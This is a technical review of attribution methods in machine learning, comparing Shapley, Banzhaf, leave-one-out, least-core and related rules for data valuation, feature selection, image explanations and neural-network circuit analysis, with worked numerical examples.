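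Beta Shapley lets the analyst give more weight to small sets. It draws q, the probability of including each other point, from a distribution with density proportional to q^(β−1)(1 − q)^(α−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Shapley value, while α = 16 and β = 1 gives an average q of 1/17. Kwon and Zou report that Beta Shapley outperformed earlier methods at finding mislabelled points, training on subsamples, and identifying the points whose addition or removal most affects the model.

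*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed the Banzhaf value as a robust way to value data. Because q is always 1/2, most of the weight falls on sets with about half the data. With 1,000 points, about 95% of it falls on sets of roughly 470 to 530 points. The Banzhaf value is also convenient to estimate, because every sampled set provides information about every point. As Liu and colleagues describe, the estimator averages v over the sampled sets that contain a point and subtracts the average over those that do not.

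For features, the useful weights can lie at the other extreme. Kwon and Zou, in *WeightedSHAP* (2022), rank features by the absolute size of their attributions and ask how well the top k alone recover the original prediction. Their measure, which should be low, is

Σ over k of | f(x) − E[f(X) | the top k features] |.

Consider f = 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect 2.1, an error of 2.6. Someone who knows only x₂ would expect −3.8, an error of 3.3. Knowing x₁ is more useful, but the Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, which rank x₂ first. Banzhaf values are the same as Shapley values when there are two features, so they also rank x₂ first. The leave-one-out effects are 3.3 for x₁ and −2.6 for x₂, which rank x₁ first. With two features, leave-one-out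 always gets this order right, because the size of the effect of removing one feature equals the error that remains when only the other is known.

With more features, leave-one-out is no longer always best. It is also difficult to estimate accurately, as a simulation with 100 equally correlated features showed:

| | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
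| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP tries several weightings and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses, here the recovery error. Kwon and Zou gave it 13 candidate weightings, including Shapley and leave-one-out, and used it to explain gradient-boosted models, which combine many decision trees, on eight real datasets. It recovered the models' predictions faster than Shapley on all eight. On a fraud dataset, its top 14 features gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, and Shapley's ranking did not reach that value with any number of features tested.

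The lower total recovery error is weak evidence, because the method chooses its weights to minimise that error and Shapley is one of the candidates, so it cannot do worse than Shapley. The fraud result is more informative because it measures how well the selected features predict the true outcomes, which the method did not directly optimise. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure for evaluating feature attributions.

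Small sets were more informative for mislabelled data, and large sets for correlated features. A method that satisfies efficiency cannot favour either. An analyst who drops efficiency can adapt the weights to the task, but has to know what the task is and how to measure success.

### Choosing a subset

A common way to choose features for a model is to rank them by Shapley value and keep the top k. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) gives three counterexamples that show how this can go wrong.

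In the simplest example, three passengers share a taxi along one route. The fare is 10 if passenger 3 is in the taxi, 7 if passenger 2 is the furthest traveller, and 3 if passenger 1 rides alone. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. If the passengers are features and the fare is the model's performance, feature 3 alone gives full performance, yet the other two have positive values because they help when feature 3 is absent. The ranking is correct, but you can't tell from the scores that the model needs only one feature, as you can from the leave-one-out effects of 0, 0 and 3.

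Fryer and colleagues also object to efficiency directly. Analysts often use a performance measure that penalises complexity, so a smaller model can score higher than the full one. Efficient attributions sum to the full model's score, but the analyst wants a subset of features that scores higher. The objection is correct that the full model's score is the wrong total for this purpose, but an analyst using a rule with a different total can still choose the wrong features.

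Their "secret holder" example shows this. Feature 1 is worth 0 alone, while features 2 and 3 are worth 7 whether used separately or together. Any set that contains feature 1 and at least one of the others is worth 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so the top two features are 2 and 3, which are worth 7. Replacing either with feature 1 would give 10. The Banzhaf values are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, so ranking by them selects the same worse pair.

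Larger values of q correct it. For a fixed q, feature 1 receives 6q − 3q² and each of the others receives 7 − 4q − 3q², so feature 1 ranks first when q is above 0.7. The two top-ranked features are then the right pair to keep, but feature 1 is the wrong choice if only one feature is kept, because it has no value alone.

The order 2, 1, 3 would be best for every number of features kept, but no symmetric rule can produce it. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so a symmetric rule gives them equal scores, and feature 1 cannot rank between them. Symmetry is a reasonable requirement for dividing credit, but it causes problems when choosing features, because an analyst who already has one of two interchangeable features may not need the other.

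Sometimes no single ranking gives the best k features for every k. Fryer and colleagues simulate an outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + noise and a fourth feature, Z, which is the same sum with different noise. Each X and each noise term has variance 4. Once the three X features are known, Z adds nothing to the prediction of Y. But dividing the explained share of variance among the four features gives Z a Shapley value of 0.26 and each X 0.16, so the top three include Z and leave out one X.

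The best subset depends on its size:

| Number of features | With Z | Without Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 75% |

The percentages are shares of variance explained. Z belongs in the best subset of one or two features but not of three, so Shapley's ranking is right for the smaller subsets. Leave-one-out gives Z zero and each X 0.125, so its ranking is right for three.

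The ranking also depends on which quantity is being explained. For a boosted-tree model trained on a million simulated cases, mean absolute SHAP values also put Z first. SAGE, which also satisfies the efficiency axiom but explains the model's loss, gave Z a score of 1 and each X a score of 4. SAGE ranked the features correctly in another experiment where SHAP failed, but neither method put the most important feature first in a simulated version of the secret-holder problem. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee good feature selection.

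### Giving up linearity too

Recent work argues that linearity is a greater obstacle to ranking than efficiency. Li, Yu and Low consider the problem of finding a set S whose features raise the prediction while the remaining features lower it, which means maximising

½ [v(S) − v(N∖S)].

A result similar to the impossibility theorem for recourse holds without assuming completeness. For any linear attribution of more than three features, there are two sets for which a test based on the attributions does no better, in the worst case, than guessing which set scores higher. The result covers Shapley, Banzhaf, leave-one-out and every other semivalue. A linear rule reduces the 2ⁿ values of v to n attributions, so many different functions v have the same attributions. The theorem shows that such a pair of sets exists, but not how often a ranking goes wrong in practice.

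*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two four-player value functions for which the Shapley ranking produces the best possible inclusion curve. For the sum of the two functions, the Shapley ranking produces the worst possible curve. Linearity requires each player's Shapley value for the sum to equal the total of its Shapley values for the two functions, even though a good order for the combined function may be unrelated to good orders for its parts.

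They explain what semivalues do when they rank. Ranking by a semivalue is equivalent to approximating v with an additive function,

v(S) ≈ b + Σ over i in S of aᵢ,

and sorting the features by aᵢ. The approximation minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights that depend on the semivalue. If v really were additive, this order would maximise the inclusion curve. When v has interactions, the result depends on how well the additive function fits. Li and colleagues replace the squared errors with errors raised to another power, p. A larger p penalises the worst errors more heavily, and in the limit only the largest error counts. With more than two players, p = 2 is the only choice that gives a linear rule.

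They tested these rules on boosted-tree models for 12 datasets, averaging the inclusion curves over 100 predictions for each. The rule with p = 5 did better than Banzhaf on 11 datasets, and better than the best of ten Beta Shapley rules, including the Shapley value, on eight. Some of the differences were tiny, and Beta Shapley had the top score on two datasets.

Li and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that experiments have shown efficiency to be unfavourable. They tested the egalitarian least core, which is nonlinear and efficient, and the closest rule without efficiency, which minimises the largest error. The efficient rule scored higher on six of the 12 datasets, lower on five and the same on one. It had the highest score of all the methods on two. In these experiments, giving up linearity helped more consistently than giving up efficiency.

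TreeGrad-Ranker, which Li, Yu and Low propose for decision trees, improves the order directly. It gives each feature its own probability of being present and adjusts these probabilities step by step to increase the objective above. At each step it calculates how much a small rise in each probability would increase the objective, and it combines these gradients into the final scores. If every feature had the same probability q, the gradient of the average of v would be the weighted Banzhaf value for that q. Semivalues average such gradients over a fixed distribution of q, whereas TreeGrad-Ranker uses the gradients at the probabilities it reaches while searching for a good set.

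Li, Yu and Low report that their method scores significantly better than semivalues on inclusion and deletion. The comparison has the same weakness as the one for WeightedSHAP, since they chose the objective for its close relation to the two scores. When every feature raises the prediction, the best S is the full set, so the objective also does little to determine the order. The ranking then depends on how the method combines the gradients during optimization.

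### Who chooses the utility and the weights

When an attribution determines payments or deletions, people have a reason to influence the calculation. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that an analyst can change the results substantially through defensible choices of the value function v, which they call the utility, even when the rule for weighting marginal contributions stays fixed.

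Suppose a firm fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The Shapley value depends on v for every subset, but the regression has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. The analyst might use a different fitting method for those subsets or treat them as worthless. This choice affects each record's Shapley value but not the model the firm uses. The data valuation package opendataval ignores sets of fewer than five points by default, which some users may not notice.

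Diehl and Wilson tested three such choices on five prediction tasks. They varied the minimum size of a set, up to 10% of the data. For regression, they switched between mean squared error and its square root, and for classification, they slightly varied the relative weight of false positives. On a credit dataset, changing the minimum size could move the median data point's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout. Across the tasks and choices, 2% to 5% of points could move into or out of the lowest-ranked 10%, which a cleaning procedure might delete.

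The argument also applies to Shapley, whose rankings were especially unstable when the researchers changed the treatment of small sets. Sets with less than 10% of the data receive about 10% of Shapley's weight. Banzhaf gives them almost none in a large dataset, and its rankings barely changed. For the other two choices, Banzhaf was about as unstable as Shapley. Beta Shapley with α = 16 and β = 1 would put about 81% of its weight on these small sets. This weighting helps to find mislabelled points, but it also makes the rankings depend heavily on how the analyst defines v for small sets.

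Leave-one-out uses only the full dataset and the sets with one point missing, so the treatment of small sets doesn't affect it. Replacing squared error with its square root can change the size of the effects but not their order. However, Diehl and Wilson note that leave-one-out handles duplicated data badly, as it does duplicated features.

Efficiency doesn't prevent manipulation through v, because an analyst can shift money from one person to another while the payouts still add up to the right total. But giving up efficiency lets people exploit the choice of attribution method too. In the four-feature example, the owner of x₄ would receive 23% of the total under Shapley and 28% under rescaled Banzhaf, and would have a reason to argue for Banzhaf. If everyone has agreed to the four Shapley axioms in advance, the owner can no longer make that argument, although people can still disagree about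 v.

### The least core

The least core keeps the requirement that attributions sum to v(N), but replaces averaging with a condition on every subset. Economists developed it for groups that might leave a joint project if their members could do better on their own. Setting v(∅) = 0, it finds attributions x₁, …, xₙ and the smallest ε ≥ 0 such that

Σ over all i of xᵢ = v(N), and Σ over i in S of xᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε for every S.

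Each group must receive at least what it could produce alone, minus a tolerance ε that is as small as possible.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) recommends the least core for images that contain "contextual distractors". A distractor lowers the score of the correct class when the rest of the image is present, even if it raises the score when little else is visible. Averaging its effect over many partial images can therefore give it a positive attribution.

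Suppose an image has two genuine features, a and b, and a distractor, d. Alone, a and b are worth 2 each and d is worth 3. Either genuine feature together with d is worth 5. The two genuine features together are worth 12, but adding d reduces this to 9. Adding d therefore raises the value by 3 when at most one genuine feature is present and lowers it by 3 when both are. Its Shapley value is 1, while the least core gives it 0.

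The sum requirement is essential to this result. Let C be everything except the distractor. The attributions of C must sum to at least v(C) − ε, and all the attributions must sum to v(N), so

attribution of d ≤ v(N) − v(C) + ε.

The right-hand side is the distractor's leave-one-out effect plus the tolerance, which in the example is −3 + 3 = 0. Without efficiency, a rule could give C its required score and still give the distractor a large positive score. Efficiency is therefore useful here for more than dividing a total, because it connects the distractor's score to its effect on the complete image.

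The limit is less informative when ε is larger. Here ε is 3, so d gets 0 even though it lowers the full score by 3. Leave-one-out gives d −3, but it leaves out the contexts in which d helps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a semivalue's attribution to a distractor moves closer to the least core's, or falls below it, as the weights shift towards larger sets. This holds if the distractor's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible.

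The least core also doesn't always give a single solution. In the example, a and b share 9, but a can receive anything from 2 to 7. The egalitarian version chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each of them 4.5. Any ranking of a and b therefore depends on this additional rule.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained a classifier on images of dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images. For 100 cat images, the marker tended to raise the cat score when little of the cat was visible and to lower it when much was visible. Shapley gave the marker a higher attribution than the least core did for most of these images.

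They then looked for natural distractors in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a set of patches that already showed much of the stove reduced the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's attribution was 3.60 under Shapley and 0.85 under the least core. A flag that reduced a flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05 had attributions of 3.76 under Shapley and 1.77 under the least core. The least core attributions were smaller in both cases but still positive. The researchers had selected regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so these examples do not show how common such distractors are.

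The main limitation is the amount of computation, since the least core has a constraint for every subset. For the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches and used 6,400 random subsets, including each patch with probability 1/2, along with the empty and full sets. The proof relies on the constraint for C, the set of all patches outside the marker, and this sample almost certainly omits it. The experiment therefore supports the approximate method but does not directly test the theorem. The researchers also cite related work finding that sampling subsets can make harmful features harder to identify, even when it still identifies the useful ones.

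## Explaining predictions in which features interact or cancel

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂), with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0). The first feature alone raises the output to 3 and the second alone raises it to 2, but together they raise it only to 3. Their separate effects sum to 5, so the interaction between them is −2. The Shapley value divides this shortfall equally, crediting the first feature with 2 and the second with 1.

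It is unclear whether the second feature deserves more than its credit of 1. It could produce 2 by itself, which suggests that 1 is too low, but removing it from the full input changes nothing, which suggests that 1 is already generous. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, here 2 and 0.

### The argument that efficiency undervalues features

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, take the first view. They measure the interaction between features i and j when the members of a set T are already present:

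I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The interaction between features i and j is the amount by which adding j changes i's marginal contribution. A feature's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other features. For the first feature in the max example, this gives 3 + ½ × (−2) = 2. Redundant features interact negatively, so they lower each other's Shapley values.

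Chang and colleagues object to efficiency on grounds taken from cooperative game theory. In a convex game, no interaction is negative, so a player contributes at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The Shapley value then gives each subgroup at least what it could produce separately, so everyone has a reason to join the full group. In the max example, the first feature could produce 3 alone but receives 2, so a rational player in its place would refuse to join. Chang and colleagues see no reason to insist on efficiency in such games. They expect neural networks to behave this way because many contain operations such as max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a region.

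They propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions (API). It keeps the effect each feature has by itself and its positive interactions, but replaces every negative interaction with zero. In convex games it equals the Shapley value. In the max example it gives 3 and 2, which sum to 5.

Their main case study has eight features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

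When all features are present, the output is 11. Feature 8 has the largest effect on its own, 7, but its Shapley value is only 2.5, while feature 4 receives 3.25. API assigns 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4, which is the ranking Chang and colleagues expect.

A second example uses the sigmoid function σ, which levels off for large inputs. In 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), either x₁ or x₂ alone brings the first term close to its maximum, so adding the other changes it very little. The Shapley values for x₁ and x₃ are 2.51 and 3.73, while the API values are 4.99 and 3.81.

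They also tested API on two image classifiers and on BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews, using gradients to approximate the interactions. For images divided into 400 patches, they added patches in order of attribution until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the whole image. API needed 203 patches on average, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), 282 for approximate Shapley values built from the same kind of interaction terms, and 343 for integrated gradients. In a negative review, the approximate Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level".

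The patch counts are good evidence that API ranked the patches usefully in these images, but they don't confirm the argument about redundancy. In the eight-feature example, API ranks feature 8 first, then its three near-substitutes, then feature 4, so it needs five features to reach the full output of 11. Shapley's order starts with features 4 and 8, which together reach 11, so something other than the undervaluation in that example must explain API's advantage on images. The classifiers and BERT also date from 2014 to 2018.

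### A reply on behalf of efficiency

A defender of efficiency can point out that Shapley's ranking in the eight-feature example is right for some purposes. Removing feature 4 lowers the function's value by 3, because the next-best feature in its group supplies only 1, whereas removing feature 8 lowers it by only 1, because three others can each supply 6.

| | Feature 4 | Feature 8 | Sum over all eight |
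|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3.25 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Banzhaf | 3.13 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| API | 4 | 7 | 32 |

Banzhaf and leave-one-out violate efficiency and still rank feature 4 first, so efficiency cannot explain that ranking. The order depends on how much weight a method gives to small sets of features, where feature 8 has few substitutes. A weighted Banzhaf value, which includes each of the other features with probability q, ranks feature 8 first only if q is below about 0.26.

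The argument about rational players is also hard to apply to features, which don't decide whether to take part in a prediction. Even the least core, which is based on what groups could produce separately, gives the same attributions as the Shapley value in the max example, 2 and 1.

Ignoring negative interactions can also hide a feature's harmful effect. In the previous section's image example, API gives the distractor 3, although adding it to the two genuine features lowers the score by 3. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing every negative interaction could misrepresent some variables when a decrease in the output matters, as in regression.

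API measures what a feature can add alone or through synergy. But someone who thinks that 2 and 1 leave out too much about the max example can instead report the interaction separately. The features' individual effects, 3 and 2, and their interaction, −2, sum to 3.

### Giving groups a value of their own

Interaction indices assign numbers to groups of features as well as to single ones. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that both kinds of attribution are weighted sums of the values v(S), with weights that differ between methods.

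Two of these indices, the Shapley-Taylor index of 2020 and Faith-Shap of 2023, keep a version of efficiency. The numbers for single features and groups together must sum to v(N) − v(∅), though the numbers for single features alone need not. In the max example, both indices give 3 and 2 for the single features and −2 for the pair. If every possible group gets a number, the numbers are the Harsanyi dividends from the section on splitting a total.

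With more than a few features, analysts usually limit the size of the groups, often to pairs. An interaction among three features then has to go somewhere else. Function B from the first section, which equals 6 only when all three features are present, shows how the indices handle this:

| | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |
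| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Shapley-Taylor divides the 6 equally among the pairs. Faith-Shap assigns the numbers that best approximate v on every subset while matching it exactly on the empty and full sets, which gives each single feature a negative value. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and adds the average interaction for each pair, so its total exceeds 6.

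Extending the Shapley axioms to groups of features doesn't produce a unique index. Chang and colleagues note that researchers have had to add further axioms, which lead to different answers. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree if no interaction involves more features than the largest permitted group.

Interaction indices solve the problem in the max example because a reader can see both what the second feature does alone and that it is redundant. But an image with 400 patches has 79,800 pairs, too many to read, so someone who needs a heat map still has to choose one number per patch.

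### Checking sums over parts of the input

When features interact, an analyst can test how well a single list of attributions represents the effects of removing smaller sets of features. In 2018 Marco Ancona and colleagues proposed a family of tests called sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features removed. A method passes the test for a given n if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the drop in output when all n are removed. Completeness is the test for the full set of features, and the test for n = 1 requires each attribution to equal the leave-one-out effect.

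No list of attributions can pass both tests in the max example, because the attributions must be 1 and 0 for n = 1 but must sum to 3 for n = 2. The same conflict arises whenever features interact. Passing with n = 1 requires each attribution to equal the feature's leave-one-out effect, so passing with every other n requires the effect of removing several features together to equal the sum of their leave-one-out effects.

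Ancona and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the sums of the attributions and the drops in output over many random sets of features of the same size. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions, so a method can do well on this measure without satisfying completeness.

When single features are removed in the eight-feature example, the correlation between their attributions and the drops in the prediction is 0.81 for Shapley and 0.15 for API. If the test instead adds each feature to an empty input, the correlation is 0.70 for Shapley and 1 for API. API perfectly tracks what these features do alone but is a poor guide to what the prediction would lose without them, while Shapley is a compromise between measuring these two effects.

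In *Soft Local Completeness* (2025), Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues use sums over parts of the input to construct attributions. They argue that ordinary completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It isn't sufficient because an analyst can usually rescale a poor heat map to the right total, and even a map that gives every pixel the same number can pass. They consider it unnecessary because several incomplete methods do well in tests, including Grad-CAM, which finds important regions from the gradients at a late layer of an image network.

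Their alternative, SLOC, shows the model many versions of an image with random patches blacked out. For each set S of visible pixels, it calculates a completeness gap:

gap(S) = [v(S) − v(∅)] − Σ over i in S of aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. SLOC starts from an initial map and adjusts it over 500 steps to reduce the average of gap(S)²/|S|. Dividing by |S| spreads the correction over all the visible pixels, since a single partial image can't show which of them caused the gap. Two further terms favour maps that are smooth and have few large values. The method needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

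Suppose the model scores an owl image 0.8, and the score stays at 0.8 when different parts of the background are hidden. A map that assigns the whole 0.8 to the region visible in every version has no gaps. If hiding either half of the owl also left the score at 0.8, every map would have at least one gap, for the same reason as in the max example.

When SLOC is applied to the max example without the smoothing terms, and each of the three non-empty sets is shown equally often, it gives 2.5 and 1.5. These sum to 4, which overstates the full output by 1, but each attribution understates its feature's effect alone by only 0.5. Shapley matches the full output exactly and understates both individual effects by 1. SLOC treats the full output as one observation among many instead of requiring the attributions to sum to it, as Shapley does.

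Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a DenseNet classifier. They subtracted each method's deletion score from its insertion score, so higher is better. SLOC scored 51.4, a learned masking method called LTX scored 46.7, Grad-CAM 44.9 and integrated gradients 32.9. A version of SLOC that picked its best map by this measure scored 56.4.

These scores favour SLOC somewhat because they measure outputs on partly hidden images, and SLOC is fitted to such outputs. FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, is a more independent test because its training images include birds with missing parts. SLOC led there by 0.78 to 0.73 on one network and 0.88 to 0.87 on another. It did worse at outlining objects, with an overlap with human outlines of 0.56, compared with 0.66 for a method called DIX. The researchers reply that the features a model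 relies on need not cover the whole object.

The results support the paper's claim that completeness is unnecessary for a useful heat map, but they don't show that dropping it caused the improvement, because SLOC also differs from integrated gradients in almost every other respect.

### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. They show that SHAP can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

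The example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, x₁ to x₄. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 if only one of them is. If both are 0, the output is 4 when x₃ is 0, 8 when x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0, and 0 when x₃ and x₄ are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ together guarantee the output of 1, so x₃ and x₄ are irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the fault solely to SHAP's use of the average output as its value function. They replace that function with one that equals 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Applying other rules to the same tree tests that diagnosis:

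| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, average output | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Banzhaf, average output | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Leave-one-out, average output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, sufficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row satisfies efficiency and has no fault, so efficiency can't be the cause. Giving up efficiency by using Banzhaf barely helps, since x₄ still has the largest score in absolute value. The value function isn't solely responsible either, because leave-one-out uses the same averages and gives both irrelevant features zero. Leave-one-out always gives irrelevant features zero, since such a feature can't change the prediction while all the others keep their actual values. The fault requires both a value function that averages over very different inputs and a rule that gives weight to small sets.

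The zeros for x₁ and x₂ in the first row come from cancellation. Fixing x₁ raises the average output when x₂ is fixed but lowers it when x₂ is free, because it then rules out the outputs of 4 and 8. Here the direction of the feature's effect depends on the other features, whereas in the room-temperature example the cancellation occurs along a single input's range.

SHAP's scores do correctly divide the difference of −0.25 between the tree's average output, 1.25, and the prediction. x₃ and x₄ affect that average, but they can't change the output for anyone whose x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Leave-one-out isn't a complete remedy, because it gives zero to features that can replace each other.

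Marques-Silva and colleagues also compared their scores with the SHAP tool's on 11 datasets, checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top-ranked features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for the iris flower data, 0.37 for a dataset on adults' incomes and almost 0 for images of handwritten digits. They treat the low figures as evidence that SHAP misleads, but the comparison shows how far the two definitions of importance differ and can't establish which one a user needs.

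A sufficiency function gives a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction the same value, 0, as the empty set. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address this by measuring how many adversarial examples a set of fixed features excludes. Here, an adversarial example is an input that changes the prediction while differing from the original input in as few features as possible. They define Shapley-like and Banzhaf-like scores for this value function. The Banzhaf-like scores don't satisfy efficiency, but both kinds satisfy a weaker condition, γ-efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to some number γ that depends on the problem.

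Suppose all the adversarial examples require changing the same three features together, and excluding all of these examples is worth 6. Fixing any one of the three features excludes them all, so this is function A from the first section, for which the Banzhaf values sum to 4.5. The Banzhaf-like scores therefore satisfy γ-efficiency with γ = 4.5. But every list of scores has some sum, so the condition rules out nothing unless γ is chosen in advance. Choosing γ in advance makes the condition strong again, because Kwon and Zou proved that the sum determines the semivalue.

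In tests on ten datasets, giving up efficiency made little difference to which features ranked highest. The average overlap between the Shapley-like and Banzhaf-like rankings was 0.95 to 0.97 on nine datasets and 0.83 on the other. The overlap between the rankings from Shapley-like scores and absolute SHAP values, which use different value functions, was only 0.11 to 0.64. The Shapley-like and Banzhaf-like rankings agree closely partly because their scores are equal whenever no adversarial example requires changing more than two features.

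## Finding which internal parts of a neural network matter

A language model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, want to know which parts of the model produce that answer. A part can be a neuron, a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes), an attention head (a unit that carries information from one word to another) or a connection between two of these. A circuit is a small set of these parts that together perform a task.

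The methods for finding which internal parts of a network matter are largely the ones already used on input features and training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Zhang, Han and colleagues, makes this point and lists direct removal, Shapley values, gradients and linear approximations for all three. A researcher who has the whole network can also test any part by ablating it, that is, replacing it with a reference value and measuring the change in output. Finding the parts that matter is difficult because networks have a great many parts, and some can stand in for others.

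### Integrated gradients between layers

In Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post, researchers at this AI safety organisation argue for integrated gradients as a measure of how strongly each unit in one layer determines each unit in a later layer. They list five requirements for such a measure. Three are completeness, linearity and the null-player condition (which they call sensitivity), applied to the value of a later unit. The other two are:

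- Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the same later activation for every input, their attributions are the same.
- Consistency under coordinate transformations: if the analyst rotates the earlier layer's coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis receives the whole attribution and the others receive zero.

The first four, without the condition on coordinates, allow more than path methods and averages of them, although the post cites Friedman's 2004 theorem to claim otherwise. For example, doubling the attributions from one path and subtracting those from another also satisfies all four. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude such combinations by forbidding negative attributions when the output never falls along the way, and the post's own proof needs the same condition.

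The fifth requirement is there because hidden layers have no obvious preferred coordinates. Suppose two neurons have activations a = b = 1, the baseline is (0, 0), and a later unit computes a²b. In rotated coordinates, one axis measures a + b and the other measures a − b (each divided by √2). The difference a − b is 0 at both the baseline and the actual activations. But along a path that raises a first and b second, the difference rises and then falls back to 0, and its attribution is −1/6. The other axis gets 7/6, so the sum is still 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the activations, the difference stays at 0 and so does its attribution. Only the straight line gives zero attribution to unchanged directions for every function, so Apollo Research chooses integrated gradients, which uses that path.

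This argument keeps the path fixed while the coordinates change. If an analyst instead recalculated Shapley values or leave-one-out effects in the rotated coordinates, the difference a − b would also receive zero, because both of the values it switches between are 0. As worded, the fifth requirement therefore excludes fewer methods than the proof suggests. Integrated gradients do have the stronger property of averaging the same gradients whichever coordinates the analyst picks.

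The case from rotation is also weaker for some layers, because they have natural coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons a meaningful basis at that point.

### The baseline and the average over a dataset

Apollo Research has no principled way to choose the baseline. A layer that receives only zeros can still output a nonzero value (a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5, for instance), so zero is a less natural choice than it looks.

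Using each layer's average activation as the baseline causes a different mismatch. Suppose a unit's activation a is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next unit computes max(0, a). Their averages are 0 and 0.5. When a is 1, the first unit's attribution is 1, because the second unit outputs 1 instead of the 0 it would output at a = 0. But the second unit is only 0.5 above its own average. The attributions into a layer therefore don't add up to the quantity that the next step has to divide.

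To find modules in a network, the researchers needed to measure the strength of each connection over a whole dataset. They tried applying integrated gradients to measures of a function's overall size, but found counterexamples in which positive and negative attributions cancelled. They chose instead the root mean square of the attributions for single inputs.

To see the difference, take a later unit that is 1 above its baseline on each of two inputs:

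| | First input | Second input | Plain average | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Connection 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.16 |

The plain average preserves completeness but makes connection 1 look irrelevant. The root mean square corrects that, but its values sum to 6.16, so it is not complete. The researchers acknowledge this and call the measure "workable in practice". They use it to rank connections even though their post lists completeness among its requirements. The absolute importance index, which counts rises and falls by size, involves the same trade-off.

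### A dispute about normalisation

One commenter on the post was sceptical of integrated gradients, though not very confident. They saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, doubted that anyone needs or wants completeness, and thought that no sensible method could provide it. They took the same view of attribution in general, including in decision making.

The person replying asked whether this scepticism extended to Shapley values in ordinary coalition games. They defended completeness because it keeps attributions normalised, and unbounded numbers hardly seemed like attributions to them. They were open to counterarguments and noted that the post calls integrated gradients only a "decent" method.

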